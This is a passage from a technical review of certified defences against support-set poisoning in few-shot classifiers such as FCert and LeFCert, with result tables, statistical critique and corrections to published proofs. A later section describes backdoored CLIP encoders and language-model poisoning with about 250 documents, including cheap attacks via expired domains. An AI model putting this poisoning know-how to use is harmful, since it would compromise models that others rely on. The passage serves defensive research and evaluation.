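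Bagging is slow, but the other methods differ too little in speed for it to affect the choice between them. The table gives the average time per test input on the bird photographs with CLIP.

| Method | Building the classifier | Classifying |
|---|---|---|
| FCert | 7.6 ms | 0.36 ms |
| Mean prototypes | 8.7 ms | 0.34 ms |
| Neighbour vote | 8.9 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Partition voting | 10.1 ms | 0.41 ms |
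| Linear probing | 112.3 ms | 0.52 ms |
| Bagging | 283.5 ms | 13.92 ms |

Wang and colleagues also tested a variant of FCert against the previous section's attack on bird photographs, where m was 5. This variant weights the remaining distances by each sample's cosine similarity to the test input. T is the number of poisoned samples in every class.

| Method | T = 0 | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 6 | T = 8 |
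|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCert | 98.0% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| Weighted variant | 98.2% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 0% |

At T = 4, the attacker has replaced 60 of the 225 support samples, and both versions have lost less than five points. Once T exceeds m, the weighted version falls faster, probably because a rival class's sample that imitates the test input has the highest similarity and so gets the largest weight. For comparison, the attack on partition voting described above needs only one replacement per class, 15 in all.

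### A second comparison, under the total budget

Lai and colleagues later re-ran FCert, partition voting and the neighbour vote as baselines for their own method, which also uses the text of the class labels. They used CLIP on 5-way 10-shot tasks, with the total budget. The table shows certified accuracy, with accuracy on clean data in the T = 0 column. The last three rows pool the three collections, which are the same size in this experiment.

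| Data set | Method | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| | Partition voting | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| | Neighbour vote | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| | Partition voting | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% |
| | Neighbour vote | 82% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| CUB200-2011 | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
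| | Partition voting | 94% | 92% | 66% | 0% |
| | Neighbour vote | 86% | 78% | 46% | 0% |
| All three | FCert | 92% | 87% | 69% | 0% |
| | Partition voting | 90% | 87% | 64% | 0% |
| | Neighbour vote | 83% | 77% | 50% | 0% |

FCert's lead over partition voting is much smaller here than its designers' results suggest. At T = 1, partition voting is ahead on two of the three collections, but the two methods' pooled figures are identical. At T = 3, FCert leads clearly on one collection, leads narrowly on another, and ties on the third.

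All the methods drop to zero at T = 5 because a class has only ten samples. With the total budget, the attacker can put all five replacements into one class. FCert's default m is 4, so at least one poisoned distance remains in the average. Five changed votes among ten subsets or ten neighbours turn even a unanimous result into a tie. More labelled examples would raise these results above zero, but a better encoder would not.

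The partition voting figures also show how much a frozen encoder contributes. On CIFAR-FS, 60% of test images are certifiably safe against three replacements among 50 labelled images. Levine and Feizi needed 50,000 labelled images to certify half of the CIFAR-10 test set against four. Unlike the older figure, the few-shot figure depends on the assumption that nobody has poisoned the encoder's training data.

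Lai and colleagues ran the same comparison on Cora and CiteSeer, two citation networks of scientific papers, where the task is to identify a paper's subject. They used the encoder GraphCLIP, which embeds a paper together with its surroundings in the network.

| Data set | Method | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | FCert | 71% | 65% | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| | Partition voting | 75% | 57% | 41% | 26% | 9% |
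| | Neighbour vote | 74% | 58% | 37% | 20% | 9% |
| CiteSeer | FCert | 53% | 47% | 34% | 19% | 6% |
| | Partition voting | 65% | 52% | 35% | 16% | 2% |
| | Neighbour vote | 59% | 49% | 29% | 9% | 3% |

On both networks, FCert is the least accurate method without poison and the most robust at T = 3 and T = 4. On CiteSeer, its clean accuracy is 12 points lower than that of partition voting, and it overtakes partition voting only at T = 3, where it certifies just 19% of the test inputs.

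The loss probably occurs because the encoder separates the classes poorly. With ten samples, the median averages only the middle two distances, so it discards information the classifier then needs, while partition voting uses all ten. When the encoder is good, the middle distances are enough to tell the classes apart, which fits FCert's clean accuracy on images.

FCert has an advantage at T = 4 because a vote among ten must be unanimous to survive four changed votes. For the neighbour vote, that means all ten samples of the predicted class must lie closer to the test input than any sample of any other class. FCert certifies every such prediction and some others. For instance, if the attacker puts all four replacements in the predicted class, the prediction survives as long as the average of that class's two largest distances stays below the average of the rival class's middle two.

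### Sampling error

Lai and colleagues computed each image result from 50 test inputs, five from each of ten random tasks, so one input changes a result by two percentage points. On the bird photographs at T = 1, partition voting led by 92% to 88%, or 46 test inputs to 44.

FCert's largest lead over partition voting is on CIFAR-FS at T = 3, where it certified 36 of 50 test inputs (72%) and partition voting certified 30 (60%). With 50 independent inputs, a result of 72% has a standard error of 6.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 83%. If the two methods were tested on different random inputs, the 12-point lead is only 1.3 standard errors. If they were tested on the same inputs, the lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if partition voting certified no input that FCert missed.

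The three collections together have 150 test inputs. On this pooled set at T = 3, FCert leads partition voting by 5 points, about one standard error, which could easily be chance. It leads the neighbour vote by 19 points, or 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

These calculations are somewhat optimistic because the five test inputs in a task share one support set, so an unrepresentative set affects all five. Lai and colleagues also evaluated FCert by drawing a single support set and testing 100 inputs from each class. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS at T = 3 was then 61%, 11 points below the 72% in the table, although the method, dataset and budget were the same. That gap is nearly as large as FCert's lead over partition voting. Reducing this kind of variation requires more support sets, because adding test inputs cannot remove it.

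The experiments by Wang and colleagues are larger, with 20 support sets per setting. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3 points for their 5-way tasks and 1.7 for their 15-way tasks. Two methods in a 5-way task would therefore have to differ by about 8 points for a single comparison to be statistically significant. However, the results under the total budget cover 18 combinations of collection, encoder and task size, and a consistent lead across all of them is stronger evidence than a lead in one. FCert therefore probably has some advantage under the total budget too, though Lai and colleagues' figures suggest that its advantage over partition voting is small with a good encoder and a few poisoned samples.

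### Improvements to voting certificates

A much better defence than partition voting may not be possible. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a learner needs n clean samples to predict accurately, the number of poisoned samples it can tolerate in a training set of N is at most proportional to N/n. The paper verifies this in several cases but does not prove it in general. In few-shot classification with C classes and K samples per class, N = CK. Even an excellent encoder needs about one sample per class, so n is at least C and the limit is proportional to K. Partition voting and FCert both have ceilings near K/2, so if the conjecture holds, another method could improve on them only by a constant factor.

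Researchers have sought such constant factors in several papers. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) split the data into smaller disjoint pieces, then combine copies of them into larger, overlapping subsets. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) replace the random draws in bagging with a hash, which limits how many voters any one sample can reach. The main weakness of bagging in Wang, Zou and Jia's few-shot setup is that some voters may receive no examples of the true class, which a similar change could prevent.

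*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves the certificate without changing the vote. The standard proof assumes that a single wrong label can flip any voter. Some voters withstand more, so a defender who examines each one can prove a larger certified size. This is unlikely to help when each voter has only one sample per class, because changing the true class's sample is enough to lose that vote.

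*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to cover false links. It divides a network's links among the voters along with the labels, so that a false link affects only one voter. Lai and colleagues measured their certificates for Cora and CiteSeer in replaced support samples. Their encoder uses information from up to three links away from each paper, so one false citation could alter several support embeddings and use up more of the budget than one replaced sample would.

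*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies a whole group of test inputs together. A separate certificate for each input is based on the worst poison for that input, but all the inputs share the same poisoned training set. The paper therefore computes the largest number of predictions that one set of changes could flip. This can raise the certified accuracy of partition voting without changing the classifier, and the same reasoning applies to trimmed distances.

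## Adding label text, bounded perturbations and shared budgets

With ten labelled examples per class, neither trimming nor voting guaranteed anything once an attacker could replace five. Lai and colleagues try to prove stronger guarantees with the same ten examples. They add the class names as evidence that the attacker cannot change. In separate variants, they limit how far each poisoned image may differ from the original or require the attacker to use one poisoned support set against many test inputs. Some of these changes alter the classifier and others restrict the attacker, so the resulting percentages do not all measure the same thing.

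### A score that uses class names

CLIP includes a text encoder, which its makers trained together with the image encoder so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. A user can therefore embed the phrase "A photo of a beetle" and measure its distance to any image. LeFCert, which Lai and colleagues proposed in October 2025, adds such distances to FCert. It builds two lists for each class and sorts both from smallest to largest:

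- d₁ to d_K, the distances from the test input to the class's K support samples
- e₁ to e_K, the distances from those support samples to the class name

LeFCert discards the m smallest and m largest values in each list. If a is the distance from the test input to the class name, the class's score is

$$R=\sum_{i=m+1}^{K-m} d_i+\lambda\,a\cdot\frac{1}{K-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{K-m} e_i,$$

and the lowest score wins. The constant λ sets the influence of the text, and λ = 0 gives FCert. Attackers cannot change a, because neither the test input nor the class name belongs to the support set. They can change both lists, because every support sample contributes one distance to each.

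An invented example with the settings for images (K = 10, m = 4 and λ = 25) shows how much the text can matter.

| | Predicted class | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Test input to samples, average of the middle two | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Samples to class name, average of the middle two | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Test input to class name | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The predicted class scores 0.60 + 25 × 0.72 × 0.70 = 13.2, and the rival scores 0.80 + 25 × 0.72 × 0.80 = 15.2. The images contribute only 0.2 of the 2.0 margin, and the text contributes the other 1.8.

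Suppose one replacement in a class can shift the average distance to the test input by 0.06 and the average distance to the class name by 0.01. Under FCert, one replacement in each class can shift the scores by 0.24 in total, which exceeds the margin of 0.2, so the prediction gets no certificate. Under LeFCert, the total shift rises to about 0.62, but the margin rises to 2.0, so the prediction is certified.

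### Bounds on two lists at once

For T ≤ m, Lai and colleagues bound the score by sliding the averaging window T places along both lists, as FCert does with one. The highest possible score is

$$U(T)=\sum_{i=m+1+T}^{K-m+T} d_i+\frac{\lambda a}{K-2m}\sum_{i=m+1+T}^{K-m+T} e_i,$$

and the lowest, L(T), has −T in place of +T. The bound is sound because a and λ are never negative, so the score cannot exceed the largest possible first term plus the largest possible second term.

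The attacker may be unable to reach both maxima with the same replacements. Suppose K = 4, m = 1 and T = 1, and the four samples have these distances:

| Sample | To the test input | To the class name |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The averages of the middle two values are 0.30 and 0.70, and the bound allows them to rise to 0.45 and 0.775. The attacker has to replace A or B to get the full rise in the first average, and C or D to get it in the second. If the two averages count about equally, the best compromise is to replace B, which gives 0.45 and 0.725.

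The default trimming limits this conflict. When K is odd, the attacker can always find T samples whose replacement shifts both windows fully. With K = 10 and m = 4, a conflict is possible only at T = 1. Conflicts can occur more often with lighter trimming. A defender could remove the conflict by checking every set of T samples. When K = 10, there are at most 252 such sets.

Copies of genuine support images are enough to reach FCert's bounds but may fall short of LeFCert's, even when the choice of samples causes no conflict. This is because the image farthest from the test input need not be the one farthest from the class name.

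The theorem that states these bounds mistakenly sorts the distances from largest to smallest. In that order, a window moved T places later in the list covers smaller distances. For the five distances 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 with m = 2 and T = 1, the supposed upper bound would be 0.25, below the clean median of 0.30. The bounds are correct with the order used in the lemma behind the theorem, from smallest to largest. The published pseudocode specifies only "sort", which in most software means ascending order, so the mistake probably did not affect the experiments.

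### What a limit on distances adds

Because cosine distance never exceeds 2, Lai and colleagues can extend the certificate beyond T = m. For the average distance to the test input, with m < T ≤ K − m − 1, the bounds become

$$U(T)=\frac{\sum_{i=m+T+1}^{K} d_i+2(T-m)}{K-2m},\qquad L(T)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K-m-T} d_i}{K-2m}.$$

In the upper bound, T − m poisoned distances of 2 remain after trimming. In the lower bound, T − m zeros remain and add nothing to the sum.

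Setting m = 0 gives a certificate for the plain mean. If the embeddings have unit length, this certificate also covers the dot-product form of the prototype rule.

To see how much the limit helps, suppose all ten samples of the predicted class are at distance 0.3 from the test input and all ten samples of the rival class are at 0.6. The table gives the certified poisoning size under the total budget.

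| Trim count m | Without a limit on distance | With distances of at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 (median) | 4 | 4 |

The limit helps when many clean distances remain to dilute the poisoned ones. At m = 4, only two distances enter the average. If the attacker puts all T = 5 replacements in the predicted class, one of those two is poisoned, and that class's average can rise to (d₁₀ + 2)/2, which is at least 1. For the prediction to hold, the rival's clean average would have to be even higher, so its middle two samples would need a negative cosine similarity to the test input on average.

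If the attacker instead puts all five poisoned examples in the rival class, that class's average distance can fall to half its smallest clean distance. For the prediction to hold, the rival's closest clean sample must then be more than twice as far from the test input as the predicted class's samples are on average. A certificate at T = 5 needs both conditions, which fits FCert's zeros at that budget.

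### A text weight that the attacker can change

LeFCert's score weights the distance from the test input to the class name by λ times the average distance from the support samples to that name. Lai and colleagues wanted the text to count for more in a class whose samples lie close to its name, reasoning that the name is then a reliable guide. Their first formula, which uses similarities, does this. They then replace every similarity with a distance, which reverses the weighting, because samples close to the name have a small average distance and so give the text a small weight.

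The reversal probably does little harm on clean data. If samples have a cosine similarity to their class name of 0.3 in one class and 0.2 in another, the original formula gives the text 50% more weight in the first class, while the distance formula gives it 12.5% less (0.7 against 0.8). A class whose samples lie close to its name also still gets a better score, because the whole text term shrinks.

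An adjustable weight is a disadvantage under attack. In the beetle-style example with margin 2.0, suppose the support sample closest to the rival's name is at distance 0.70. At T = 5, the certificate must account for a poisoned sample at distance zero from that name, which lowers the average from 0.72 to 0.35. The rival's text term then falls from 14.4 to 7.0, far below the predicted class's score of 13.2.

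With a fixed weight of 25 × 0.72 = 18, poisoning could not change either text term. Suppose the predicted class's farthest sample is at 0.40 from the test input and the rival's nearest is at 0.30. Five replacements could then raise the predicted class's score to 2.40 + 12.6 = 15.0, still below the rival's 15.2, or lower the rival's score to 0.30 + 14.4 = 14.7, still above the predicted class's 13.2. Splitting the replacements between the two classes does less damage, so this simpler classifier would certify the prediction at T = 5, where LeFCert cannot.

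The score's scale also depends on m, because the first term is a sum and the second contains an average. With K = 10, the sum includes eight distances at m = 1 but only two at m = 4, so the same λ gives the text four times the relative weight at m = 4. Lai and colleagues found that the largest m worked best, but part of that advantage may come from the extra weight on the text.

### Measured gains

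On tieredImageNet at T = 3, LeFCert certified 92% of the test inputs in a 5-way 10-shot task, against FCert's 70%. Across all three image collections, LeFCert certified 136 of 150 test inputs at that budget and FCert certified 104. This 21-point gap is nearly five standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, though chance could explain FCert's small lead over partition voting. At T = 5, LeFCert also certified nothing.

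The method also raised certified accuracy on citation networks at T = 3, from 31% to 45% on Cora and from 19% to 49% on CiteSeer. Lai and colleagues report that its lead over FCert grows with the number of classes and of samples per class.

LeFCert takes slightly longer to run than FCert. For ten tasks with five test inputs each, it took 2.1 seconds on CIFAR-FS and 5.5 on tieredImageNet, compared with 1.9 and 5.3 for FCert.

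### When the attacker may only make small changes

LeFCert-L assumes a weaker attacker, who may alter T support images, but only slightly. The vector of all the pixel differences must have length at most r. An ordinary encoder offers no useful guarantee against this attacker, because a tiny change in pixels can move an embedding a long way.

The remedy is randomized smoothing. The user adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, embeds each noisy copy and averages the embeddings. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved that if every embedding has length one and the noise has standard deviation σ, changing the image by r moves the exact average by at most

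$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}.$$

Two similar images produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much. Adding more noise increases the overlap between the distributions and strengthens this guarantee, but it also hides the content of the image.

With the settings in LeFCert-L, σ = 1 and r = 0.1, altering a support image can move its embedding by at most about 0.08. By the triangle inequality, its Euclidean distance to the test input or to a class name can then change by no more than that amount. The same limit applies to a trimmed average of these distances, however many images are altered, so the certificate does not collapse at T = m + 1.

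Pautov and colleagues had used the result to protect the test input instead of the support set. They divide the distance from the smoothed embedding to the boundary between two prototypes by the smoothing constant, which gives a safe radius in pixels. The denominator of their printed formula for this distance contains the squared gap between the prototypes, but it should contain the unsquared gap. For prototypes at 0 and 0.5 and an embedding at 0, the boundary is 0.25 away, but the formula gives 0.5. This error does not affect LeFCert-L, which uses only the smoothing bound.

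Noise with σ = 1 is as large as the whole pixel range, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 as usual. LeFCert-LD therefore runs a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, on each noisy copy before passing it to the encoder. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and encoder together are also a function with outputs of length one.

The table gives certified accuracy on the three image collections. LeFCert's figures hold for arbitrary replacement, while the other two methods' figures hold only for changes of length 0.1 or less.

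| Data set | Method | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | LeFCert-L | 76% | 70% | 44% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| | LeFCert-LD | 68% | 52% | 38% | 24% | 6% | 2% |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | LeFCert-L | 84% | 66% | 42% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| | LeFCert-LD | 96% | 94% | 74% | 62% | 48% | 28% |
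| CUB200-2011 | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | LeFCert-L | 80% | 70% | 48% | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| | LeFCert-LD | 90% | 80% | 70% | 54% | 28% | 22% |

The 48% on tieredImageNet at T = 7 does not show that smoothing is the better defence. Lai and colleagues present it as a gain over baselines that score zero, but those baselines face an attacker who can swap in any image. Plain LeFCert beats both smoothed versions on every collection at T = 1 and T = 3, where a fair comparison is possible because its guarantee against arbitrary replacement also covers small changes.

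The permitted changes are also tiny. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, and a change of length 0.1 can alter about 650 of them by one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Changing every value by 5% of the range, roughly the limit Oldewage and colleagues set for their attacks, would give a change of length about 19.

Denoising recovers much of the lost clean accuracy on tieredImageNet and the bird photographs, but on CIFAR-FS it lowers accuracy from 76% to 68%. CIFAR-FS images are 32 by 32 pixels and probably retain too little information under so much noise for the diffusion model to reconstruct them. The model had an advantage on tieredImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet, from which that dataset is drawn.

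The certificates for both smoothed versions also have a statistical gap. Averaging over all possible noise is impossible, so Lai and colleagues use 1,000 noisy copies and add a margin of error to each distance. Pautov and colleagues had warned that such a margin covers the average distance of the noisy embeddings, while the proof depends on the distance of the average embedding. For example, if noise puts an embedding at (1, 0) half the time and at (−1, 0) the other half, the average distance from the origin is 1, but the average embedding is at the origin.

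Pautov and colleagues avoid the problem by computing two independent averages and estimating the squared distance from their dot product. LeFCert's smoothed variants would need a similar correction. The margin already in their formula is 0.086 per distance at 95% confidence with 1,000 copies, slightly more than the 0.08 the attacker can achieve.

Smoothing is expensive as well. Ten tasks on tieredImageNet took 51 seconds with LeFCert-L and just over an hour with LeFCert-LD.

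### One poisoned set against many test inputs

All test inputs share one poisoned support set, but certifying each input separately doesn't take this into account. Suppose an attacker can make four replacements, and one input's predicted label flips only if all four are in class A, while another's flips only if all four are in class B. Neither input can be certified on its own, but no single attack can flip both labels.

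LeFCert-C uses this to certify a group of test inputs together. It lists every way of dividing the T replacements among the classes, including those that leave some of the budget unused. For T = 4 and five classes, there are 126 possibilities. For each division, it counts the test inputs whose labels might change. The largest count is the most labels that any one attack can flip. Chen and colleagues had already derived a collective certificate for bagging in 2022, and they treat the separate certificate for each input as a special case of it.

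The classifier and the attacker are the same as for LeFCert, so the whole gain comes from a better proof. The table gives certified accuracy for one support set per collection, with 100 test inputs from each of five classes.

| Data set | LeFCert, T = 3 | LeFCert-C, T = 3 | LeFCert, T = 4 | LeFCert-C, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 96% | 97% | 90% | 94% |
| tieredImageNet | 85% | 91% | 71% | 85% |
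| Cora | 37% | 46% | 24% | 41% |
| CiteSeer | 41% | 55% | 15% | 31% |

The collective certificate is never worse than the separate ones, but the gain could differ with other support sets. It also guarantees less about any individual. A result of 85% means that at least 85% of this group would keep their correct labels under any one attack, but it doesn't identify which ones. A hospital could use that to estimate its overall error rate, but not to reassure a particular patient.

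The published algorithm does not achieve all of the possible gain. When it checks a test input against a rival class, it assumes that class contains all the replacements not used on the predicted class. If the attacker replaces two samples in class A and two in class B, the check for a test input predicted as A should allow for two poisoned samples in B and none in C, D or E, but the algorithm assumes two in each of the four. This is stricter than necessary, so the guarantee remains valid, but the reported gains are too low if the experiments used the same rule.

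The certificate could also be tighter, because it fixes only how many samples the attacker replaces in each class and still lets the attacker choose different samples and different poison for each test input. The collective calculation took about 6 seconds on the image collections, compared with 2.4 to 2.7 seconds for LeFCert. Lai and colleagues report under 25 seconds with 20 samples per class.

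### Class names without any examples

A user could also discard the support samples and give each test input the label whose name is nearest. This classifier has no support set to poison, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at any T. Lai and colleagues describe the approach and call its performance limited, but they omit it from their comparison of certified defences.

Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette (2024), in *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification*, measured the accuracy of a large version of CLIP using class names alone. It reached 98.5% on 5-way tasks from CIFAR-FS, where LeFCert certified 96% at T = 3 and nothing at T = 5. It reached 99.4% on miniImageNet, which, like tieredImageNet, is a subset of ImageNet. On CUB200-2011 it reached 92.0%, in tasks that often had more than five species. LeFCert certified 84% on 5-way tasks from CUB200-2011 at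 T = 3.

The comparison is inexact because the encoders may differ. On CIFAR-FS, mean prototypes built from five images per class reached 96.5% in tests by Ferragu and colleagues, while FCert reached only 88% with ten images in experiments by Lai and colleagues. This suggests that Lai and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP. But their LeFCert reached 98% with the same encoder as FCert, and most of the extra accuracy must have come from the class names, so a classifier using only the names would probably do well with that encoder too. CIFAR-FS may also overstate CLIP's accuracy, because CLIP's makers found a 5% overlap between its training data and CIFAR-100, the source of CIFAR-FS, and the overlap improved the results.

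*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, gives further evidence that class names are useful. On average across the paper's test collections, a classifier built only from the names matched a linear classifier trained on four labelled images per class. The paper also describes an attempt to combine the two by pulling the trained weights towards those derived from the names, but tuning often made the pull so strong that the result was just the names-only classifier.

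Labelled examples are worth the poisoning risk when the class names carry too little information. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with labels such as "Tagalog character 1", names alone gave 6.5% accuracy and mean image prototypes gave 69.0%. On fungi labelled with scientific names, the figures were 23% and 59%. Images also did better than names on the bird photographs, 96.7% against 92.0%, but a modest attack could cancel that small difference. A user with informative class names should therefore measure the names-only classifier first, and add labelled examples only if they raise accuracy by more than poisoning could lower it.

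## The premises of the guarantee, tested one by one

A user who sees a certified poisoning size of 2 next to a prediction will probably conclude that the prediction is safe if an attacker has poisoned at most two samples. That conclusion depends on six premises.

1. The encoder is trustworthy. No attacker has influenced how it turns inputs into embeddings.
2. Poisoned samples are a minority in every class, and their number stays within the budget T.
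3. Every class keeps its K samples. The attacker can replace samples but cannot add or remove any.
4. The test input is clean.
5. The classifier would have labelled the test input correctly without the attack.
6. Most samples of a class resemble the inputs that belong to it.

The proofs behind FCert and LeFCert establish only that the label stays the same. They require the encoder and test input to be fixed, but they hold even if someone has already tampered with both. The unchanged label is safe only if the other premises are also true.

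### A backdoored encoder

An attacker can give an encoder a backdoor by tampering with its training data or weights. The encoder then behaves normally on ordinary images but maps any image containing a trigger, such as a small patch, close to the images of a class the attacker chose.

Suppose a stop sign carries such a patch. Its distances are between 0.9 and 1.1 to the five stop-sign samples and between 0.1 and 0.3 to the five speed-limit samples. FCert labels it a speed limit with a certified size of 2, the highest possible with five samples, because every speed-limit sample is closer than every stop-sign sample. The certificate is valid and every support sample is genuine, but the label is wrong. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tests its detector on cases of this kind, including one that pairs an encoder backdoored on CIFAR-10 with a classifier trained on clean photographs of house numbers.

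Planting a backdoor takes few poisoned images. For *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on 2.3 million image-caption pairs. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, about 230, was enough for a patch to trigger the backdoor every time on one type of encoder. Another type needed ten times as many. Large training sets are often lists of links, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and put new images at the old addresses. Huang and colleagues cite research estimating that controlling 0.01% of such a data set costs less than $100.

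Their models were weak, with about 17% accuracy on ImageNet, and the encoders people download were trained on far more data. The extra data may not protect those encoders. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. It is uncertain whether image encoders behave the same way. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons captions, also describes the number of poisons as decisive, but its attack needed more of them on a noisier data set.

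A backdoor can arise by accident. Huang and colleagues noticed that their training data contained 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. They searched a public CLIP model for a matching trigger and found a pattern that changed the label of 99% of ImageNet test images. The success rate alone does not prove a backdoor, because such searches can also find patterns that fool clean encoders. However, Huang and colleagues report recovering the cake pattern from both this model and their own.

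Wang and colleagues leave compromised encoders to future work. They argue that known targeted attacks on training data affect only a few chosen inputs, while untargeted ones require control of the whole data set. This is a fair answer for attacks on single images, but a trigger works on any image that carries it. Freezing the encoder also preserves the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakens a backdoor, but *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) notes that CLIP typically gets no such training after deployment.

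The best remedy is to remove suspicious training data and retrain, which only the organisation that trains the encoder can do. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of training pairs that looked most like outliers and trained again, the attack's success rate fell below 1% for most triggers. Someone who downloads a finished encoder can instead compare it with encoders they trust. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a small network to judge whether the suspect encoder's embedding of an image fits the trusted encoders' embeddings, and treat disagreement as a sign of tampering. They report large improvements against more than ten attacks. The comparison works only if the trusted encoders lack the same backdoor, and the birthday-cake backdoor apparently got into two separately trained models.

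Repairing the encoder is possible but can lower accuracy. In a test on traffic signs, the method in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) reduced an attack's success rate from 99% to 5%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 82% to 72%.

### Several images from one source

The budget T counts samples, but an attacker usually controls a source, such as a website or an annotator's account. A user who collects five pictures of a rare orchid may get all five from the same hobbyist's site. An attacker who takes over that site poisons all five, and no rule that summarises the class can recover.

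Suppose an attacker controls one source in ten. If five examples come from five unrelated sources, the chance that at least three are poisoned, enough to defeat the median, is 0.9%. If three or more of the five share a source, the chance is 10%. Collecting more examples helps only when they are independent. The chance of a poisoned majority falls to 0.003% with 15 examples from separate sources, but stays at 10% if all 15 come from one source.

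Errors in web data often occur in groups like this. Besides the birthday cakes, Huang and colleagues found placeholder images with a notice that the original was no longer available, still paired with the old captions. When a host deletes its pictures, every link to that host can return the same placeholder. Three placeholders among a class's five samples would determine its median distance, even without an attacker.

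A user can repair this premise by counting sources. If no source supplies more than s samples to a class, a certificate for T replacements per class covers T/s compromised sources, rounded down. With 15 samples, m = 7 and at most three samples per source, the certificate covers at most two sources. Limiting each source to one sample per class raises the maximum to seven.

The per-class budget is useful when one source contributes to every class. Suppose five photographers each supply one picture of every class in a 5-way task, giving five samples per class. One dishonest photographer controls five samples, more than any certificate under the total budget can allow. Under the per-class budget, the same attack counts as T = 1 because it poisons one sample in each class. Partition voting can also tolerate this attack if each photographer's pictures form one subset, because the dishonest photographer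 then controls a single vote. Both remedies depend on knowing where the images came from, which can be hard to establish because copies of one picture can circulate on many sites.

### Adding, deleting and relabelling samples

Wang et al. and Lai et al. both require every class to have K samples after the attack. A user who takes whatever is in a shared folder does not meet that condition. The effect on FCert is easy to calculate for the earlier example, where the predicted class has five samples and the score is the median distance.

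| Attack on the predicted class | Distances afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Replace the nearest sample with a distant one | 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, far | 0.45 |
| Add a distant sample | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, far | 0.375 |
| Delete the nearest sample | 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.375 |

Adding or deleting a sample moves the median half a place in the sorted list, so replacing one, which does both, moves it a whole place. With odd K and the default m, a per-class certificate for T replacements therefore also covers any mixture of up to 2T additions and deletions in each class. The user has to recalculate m for the new class size, because if m stays at 2 and the attacker deletes one of five samples, trimming leaves nothing to average.

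Relabelling an image removes it from one class and adds it to another, so it shifts each class's median by half a rank. In the example, the rival's distances were 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. Three relabelled images can bring the scores to 0.525 for the original class and 0.60 for the rival, which leaves the predicted label unchanged. Four can bring them to 0.60 and 0.50, which flips it.

LeFCert depends more on equal class sizes, because its score adds up the remaining image distances instead of averaging them. With ten samples and m = 4, two distances remain. If an attacker deletes one sample, m is still 4 but only one distance remains, so this part of the score falls by about half. In the earlier example, the image parts of the scores were 0.60 and 0.80. With λ = 0.7, the text weight that Lai and colleagues use for citation networks, the full scores are 0.95 for the predicted class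 and 1.20 for the rival. Deleting one of the rival's samples lowers its score to about 0.80, which flips the label. With λ = 25, their setting for images, the text part outweighs this drop and the label doesn't change. Dividing the sum by the number of remaining distances would fix the problem.

Drawing exactly K samples from whatever is available keeps class sizes fixed, but an attacker can still flood the pool. If the attacker adds 25 poisoned images to a pool of 100, a random draw of five contains a poisoned majority (at least three) 5.4% of the time. If the attacker adds 100, this happens half the time. A user can prevent this by choosing the pool before an attacker could know about the task, or by limiting how much each source can contribute.

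### Altered test inputs

An attacker who changes the test input changes its distances to all the samples, including those nobody has touched.

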